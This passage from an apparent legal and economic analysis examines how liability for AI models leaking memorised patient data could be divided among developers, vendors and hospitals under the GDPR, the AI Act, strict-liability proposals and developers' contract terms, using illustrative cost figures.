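| Developer | 200,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Deployers | 500,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Everyone | 700,000 | 0.25 | 250,000 | 950,000 |

Total cost is lowest when only the developer acts, because once it has, action by the deployers would cost 500,000 and prevent only 250,000 of harm.

If only the deployers are liable, each of them spends 5,000 to save 10,000 of expected damages. The developer would save nothing by acting, so it does nothing, and the total cost is 1,500,000. If only the developer is liable, it spends 200,000 to save 1,500,000 and the deployers do nothing, so the total cost is 700,000.

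Under joint liability, the patient can claim everything from either company, and the companies then divide the cost. If they divide it equally, the developer's measure saves it at least 375,000 whatever the deployers do, so it acts. Once the developer acts, a deployer's measure saves that deployer only 1,250, so the deployer does not pay the 5,000 it would cost. The total is again 700,000. The developer acts regardless of what the deployers do if its share exceeds about 27%. Between about 13% and 27%, it may not act if the deployers already do, and below about 13% it never acts.

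Deployers who bear all the liability could in principle pay the developer for its measure, and each would gain if all of them paid 2,000. But a deployer acting alone would have to pay the whole 200,000, and each would prefer the others to pay. The developer could include the measure and raise its price, but only if customers can see what they are paying for. In Shavell's example, diners who know only how risky restaurants are on average will not pay more at a restaurant that spends more on hygiene, so it has no reason to spend the money. Hospitals are in the same position as the diners because they can't measure rare leaks themselves.

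Suppose people can trace only one leak in ten to its cause, and the companies pay nothing for untraced leaks. The developer's measure then costs 200,000 but saves it only 150,000 in expected damages, and a deployer's measure costs 5,000 but saves it only 1,000. Neither party acts under any of the three rules, so the total goes back to 2,000,000. A developer that bears all the liability starts to act when people trace more than about 13% of leaks, while the threshold for deployers that bear all of it is 50%. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by ten, but compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR is meant to make up for the loss, not to punish.

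The best division of work changes if the measure costs each deployer only 1,000, perhaps because the software that compares names comes with the patient record system. The total is then 550,000 if everyone acts, 700,000 if only the developer acts, and 1,100,000 if only the deployers act.

| Who is liable | Deployer's measure costs 5,000 | Deployer's measure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Deployers act: 1,500,000 | Deployers act: 1,100,000 |
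| Developer | Developer acts: 700,000 | Developer acts: 700,000 |
| Both, in equal shares | Developer acts: 700,000 | Everyone acts: 550,000 |

Sharing works here because each side still saves more than it spends, as long as the deployers bear more than 40% of the cost of a leak and the developer bears more than about 27%. If a court put 80% on the developer, the deployers would bear only 20% and would drop a cheap and useful check. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) reconsiders the cheapest cost avoider with this kind of loss-sharing in mind.

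Another rule reaches 550,000 without the need to find the right percentages. Shavell describes strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays for everything unless the other party took too little care. In a leak the patient can do nothing to reduce the risk, so the defence has to apply between the companies. The developer would reimburse the deployer for every leak, except where the deployer had skipped the name check. A deployer that skipped it would bear 5,000 of expected loss to save 1,000, so it would check. The developer would still spend 200,000, because doing so cuts its payments from 1,000,000 to 250,000. A court would have to judge only the deployer's care, and finding out whether a hospital ran a name check is much easier than finding out whether a developer cleaned its corpus well.

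### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability can give it too little reason to prevent a leak. Suppose one of the deployers in the first version of the example is a clinic with assets of 400,000. A leak costs 1,000,000, but the clinic would pay only 400,000 and close. Cutting its risk from 2% to 1% therefore saves it an expected 4,000. The measure costs 5,000, so the clinic doesn't adopt it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the hospital case it mostly concerns the vendor, which may be a small firm with a few thousand patients' letters.

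Joint liability protects the patient from this, but it does little to make the poor company more careful. Compulsory insurance can change that, because an insurer that would have to pay the full 1,000,000 has a reason to demand tests or charge careless vendors more. Rules that apply before any leak can also work, because they do not depend on what the company could pay afterwards.

### What each regime rewards

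For leaks, the GDPR currently works much like a rule that only deployers pay, because a deployer's part in a leak is far easier to prove than the developer's. Suppose, in the example, that the hospitals pay for every leak and recover half from the developer in the one case in ten where they can prove its share. The developer's measure would then save it only 75,000 a year, so it does not spend the 200,000. The hospitals spend 500,000, and the total is 1,500,000.

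A data protection authority can change that, because a fine does not have to match the harm. If the developer paid the full 1,000,000 plus a fine of 500,000 for each leak traced to it, its measure would save 225,000 a year even if only one leak in ten were traced. But the fine deters only if developers believe it will be imposed, and no authority has yet fined a company for leaking memorised data. An authority can also raise the chance that a leak is traced by ordering searches of training data, which would do more for patients who want to know where a leak came from as well as to deter future ones.

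The AI Act's duties apply before anything goes wrong. If the law required the developer in the example to carry out its measure, the total would be 700,000 even if nobody ever traced a leak. But the regulator would have to choose the right measure and check that the developer carries it out. Wrongly requiring everyone to act in the first version of the example would raise the total to 950,000. The Act imposes such duties for personal data mainly on high-risk systems, which gives a vendor a reason to describe its assistant as a plain drafting tool and to leave out features that recommend treatment.

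Victims can rarely prove their claims in court, and the awards are small. If each leak cost the developer only the €2,000 that the Düsseldorf court awarded for a misdirected medical file, preventing 1.5 leaks a year would save it €3,000. Damages alone would justify spending €200,000 only if each leak cost the developer about €133,000, or 67 such awards. Leaking a single letter would not cost that much, but a leak that exposed a hundred patients might, especially if one organisation sued for all of them, as a 2020 EU directive on representative actions allows.

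### Reasons not to test and reasons to publish

When liability depends on what a company knew, the company can have a reason not to find out about leaks. If a hospital tests its assistant and finds a stranger's name in the output, it may have to notify the authority and stop using the assistant. If it keeps using the assistant, a later claimant can ask why. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant leaks. A thorough test costs 1,000. If the test finds a leak, reporting it and replacing the assistant costs 50,000. If the hospital does not test and the leak comes to light later, it pays 200,000.

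When one leak in ten comes to light, testing costs the hospital 6,000 on average and not testing costs 2,000, so the hospital saves money by not testing. When every leak comes to light, not testing costs 20,000, so the hospital tests. An authority can also encourage testing by making it less expensive to report a leak. If it treated a prompt and honest report so leniently that reporting and repair cost only 5,000, testing would cost 1,500 on average, and the hospital would test even when only one leak in ten comes to light.

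The GDPR gives companies less to gain from not knowing whether a model leaks, because Article 32 requires regular testing where appropriate and a controller must be able to show that it complied. But the duty is vague, and a small test that found no leaks would look like compliance. The proposed exception for residual health data would similarly tempt developers not to look for such data.

Publishing the weights can also remove duties, because a developer that hosts nothing no longer has to help its customers as their processor and may escape joint liability under Article 82. In the first version of the example, a developer that bears half the cost of leaks spends 450,000 a year on its measure and its share of the damages. If publication freed it from liability, it would spend nothing, the deployers would have to act instead, and the total yearly cost would rise from 700,000 to 1,500,000.

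Few developers would give up hosting fees just to avoid awards of a few thousand euros, and most have other reasons to publish model weights, such as attracting researchers or winning users from a rival. Whatever its motive, a developer that expects no claims after release has little reason to pay for differential privacy or thorough filtering beforehand. The law could correct this by attaching the duty to training and requiring memorisation tests before publication. The GDPR partly does so already, since a developer that publishes weights containing personal data is a controller for the publication.

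### Strict liability on the model of medicines

Hacker proposes a form of strict liability for AI based on section 84 of the German Pharmaceutical Act. That section requires a drug company to pay, even without fault, if a medicine used as intended causes harm beyond what medical science considers acceptable. Under Hacker's proposal, the developer or deployer of a model that invents false statements would pay, even if it had not been careless, when the model's error rate exceeded a scientifically acceptable level and someone suffered serious harm. Deleting the model would be a last resort.

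The proposal covers information that a model invents, but it is easy to argue for extending it to memorised data. A doctor who asks for a discharge letter is using the assistant as intended. The patient is a stranger to the developer and can neither avoid the product nor bargain over its price, and Shavell's argument for strict liability is strongest in such cases. Other parts of the German statute suit leaks even better than its liability rule. If a medicine was capable of causing the harm, the law generally presumes that it did. The injured person can demand information from the manufacturer, and manufacturers must have insurance or similar cover. In the example, such a presumption could raise the share of leaks that are traced well above 13%, the level at which the developer starts to act.

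The weakest part of the proposal is the threshold. Hacker explains the German rule as a bargain in which society allows useful but risky medicines and the manufacturer pays for the resulting harm. Yet the proposed liability begins only above the accepted level of risk, so people whom a model harms within that level receive nothing. The level would also be hard to set for leaks, since a rate that looks tiny in one hospital adds up across many. A rule that made companies pay for every leak of medical data would be simpler and leave less to dispute in court. It would also have to drop the requirement of serious harm, which could exclude most leaks.

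Critics of strict liability generally object that it makes one party pay for what others do. This is a real difficulty for models because a vendor may have retrained the model, whereas a drug reaches the patient as the factory made it. Hacker and Holweg argue that the maker of a base model should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from how a customer applies it, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. On that view, the vendor should be the strictly liable "manufacturer" of a model that leaks clinical notes. The view would not settle who is liable when fine-tuning brings out text from the developer's own corpus, but sharing the cost would be the natural answer, since both companies contributed to the leak. Hacker also supports letting an injured person claim the whole loss from either company when both have breached their duties.

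Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. AI assistants are now common, so courts have a reason not to apply it to them. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that requiring an activity to be uncommon is a mistake. His earlier work suggests that this is because even careful companies cause some accidents, and under a negligence rule their prices leave out what those accidents cost other people, however common the activity is.

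Some opponents worry that strict liability would keep useful products off the market. This concern has some merit where an assistant benefits people who do not pay for it, because the developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. The concern is weaker for small developers than people assume. A firm that could not pay a large award already has too little reason to be careful, and strict liability without insurance would barely change its behaviour.

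### What developers' standard terms cover

Companies can also divide the cost of leaks by contract, usually with an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. In the hospital case, the vendor normally accepts the developer's published terms and then signs a separate contract with the hospital.

The indemnities in the published terms protect customers against intellectual property claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* promise to defend customers against claims that the service, its training data or an authorised output infringes an intellectual property right. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make a similar promise to business customers about the outputs they receive. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describe a commitment to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over output, but customers of its configurable services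 qualify only if they have applied all the required safeguards. None of these promises covers a patient's claim that an output revealed a diagnosis. A vendor whose assistant reproduces a patient's medical history therefore has to pay for its own defence, although the developer might have defended it if the assistant had reproduced a page of a novel.

Even the intellectual property promises cover less in a product like the discharge-letter assistant. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filters, combined the output with other companies' products, or had no right to use its fine-tuning files. Anthropic excludes claims arising from the customer's modifications or from data the customer supplied. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes and builds a product around it routinely does several of these things.

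Customers' promises to developers can be broader. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement required customers to cover outsiders' claims related to "Customer Content", which it defined as both input and output. Suppose that a developer using these terms trained its model on a relative's fundraising page, the page's contents appeared in a draft, and the patient sued the developer. Read literally, the agreement would require the vendor to reimburse the developer for a claim over text the vendor had never seen, and the liability cap would not limit the amount. The older OpenAI *Business Terms* required customers to cover only claims about input. OpenAI replaced the May 2025 text in January 2026, so a vendor should check whether the current version keeps the broader definition.

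| Subject | Anthropic's commercial terms | OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, with its service terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Inputs, other data it supplied, forbidden uses | Inputs, outputs, its own applications, forbidden uses |
| Limit on most other liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months |
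| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering | No model extraction attacks, no bypassing of safeguards |

A cap at 12 months' fees affects a developer much as being too poor to pay full damages does in the economic theory, except that the developer has chosen the limit. If each customer in the example pays 60,000 a year and the cap limits the developer's liability to that amount per leak, the developer's measure saves it 90,000 a year in liability but costs 200,000. The developer will therefore not take the measure, however rich it is. A vendor that pays 60,000 in fees and loses 1,000,000 through a leak gets back at most 60,000. The newer OpenAI agreement keeps the 12-month limit, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

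Developers have a sensible reason for banning these tests, which is to stop customers from copying their models or extracting private data. But a hospital that wants to know whether an assistant leaks has to try to make it leak, and that could breach the May 2025 agreement. The hospital would also lose the protection that the agreement otherwise gives customers against claims for indirect losses. It should therefore get written permission before testing a hosted model this way.

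In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) promises to notify customers of personal data breaches without undue delay, to help them respond, and to allow an audit once a year at the customer's expense or, where the law permits, to supply a summary of its own audit reports instead. These promises cover only "Customer Data", the personal data that OpenAI processes on a customer's behalf. That would include the clinical notes a vendor uploads for fine-tuning and the hospital's prompts, but not the web pages used to train the base model. The vendor therefore has some right to information in variants B and C, but none in variant A.

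Some of the terms do protect patients. Anthropic promises not to train on customers' content from its commercial services, and OpenAI promises not to train on customers' content unless the customer explicitly agrees. This closes one route by which patients' letters could enter a later model's training data and leak. However, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension of its service, even one the law requires, so its customers would bear their own losses if an authority ordered a model offline.

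### Why a contract does not bind the patient

The patient signed none of these contracts, so they don't limit the patient's legal claims. Under Article 82 the patient can still sue the hospital for the whole loss, even if the vendor has agreed to bear the cost of all leaks. If a contractual cap or the vendor's insolvency stops the hospital from recovering the full amount from the vendor, the hospital bears the rest. The new product liability directive expressly stops manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. Authorities can also fine a controller for its own breach, whatever its suppliers have promised. In some countries a promise to cover someone else's fine may be unenforceable.

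The companies' promises to each other do not help the patient either. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights, so a patient could not claim on an indemnity if the hospital failed to pay.

Contracts still affect patients, because the company that finally bears the cost has the strongest reason to prevent the next leak. If the vendor indemnifies the hospital completely, the hospital, like a deployer under developer-only liability, has little financial reason to pay even 1,000 for the name check. The contract can avoid this as the contributory negligence rule does, by making the indemnity depend on the hospital taking its own precautions.

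### Clauses for the hospital's contract

The outline below is for the hospital's contract with the vendor. Its suggested deadlines are meant to fit the GDPR's 72-hour limit for notifying the authority.

| Clause | Outline |
|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor states whose notes it used, on what legal ground, how it cleaned them, and how many names a sample check found afterwards. It passes on the developer's documentation. |
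| Test reports | Before delivery and after each change of model, the vendor tests the base and fine-tuned models with realistic letters. It reports the number and type of queries, every leak found and, where it can, the probability of real names from the notes. |
| Model changes | The vendor keeps the model at a fixed version and gives 30 days' notice of a new one, except for urgent security repairs. |
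| Permission to test | The hospital or its expert may try to extract training data from the assistant. The vendor obtains the developer's consent if the model is hosted. |
| Records | The vendor keeps full prompts, raw outputs and model versions for at least six months, gives the hospital access, and suspends deletion on request. |
| Incidents | Each side tells the other about a suspected leak within 24 hours, including leaks at the vendor's other customers. The vendor searches its notes within 48 hours and asks the developer to search its data within 30 days. |
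| Repair | The vendor blocks the leaked details at once, repeats the fine-tuning without the source letter within 30 days, and pays for a substitute if it cannot. |
| Indemnity | The vendor covers patients' claims, notification and investigation costs from leaks of data that the hospital did not supply, provided that the hospital ran the name check and a doctor read the letter. The hospital gives no indemnity for such outputs. |
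| Cap and insurance | A separate cap for personal data follows the likely loss and not the annual fees. The vendor shows each year that its insurance covers that amount. |
| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect the notes, the cleaning process and the test logs once a year and after any leak. |

The clause on test reports needs to be detailed, because a promise of "appropriate testing" would let the vendor stop after a hundred queries. The incident clause binds both parties to fill the gap that the GDPR leaves between separate controllers. If the hospital also supplies notes, it should require the vendor to keep them and the original base model.

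A single hospital has little chance of changing a large developer's standard terms, and a small vendor cannot promise what the developer refuses to give it. Hospitals that buy together have a better chance. A hundred hospitals that share the 200,000 in the example pay 2,000 each, and one expert can read the test report for all of them. If the vendor still refuses most of the clauses, the hospital should insist on the test reports, the records and the search deadlines before it argues about the indemnity. Without evidence of where a name came from, it may never be able to show that the indemnity applies.
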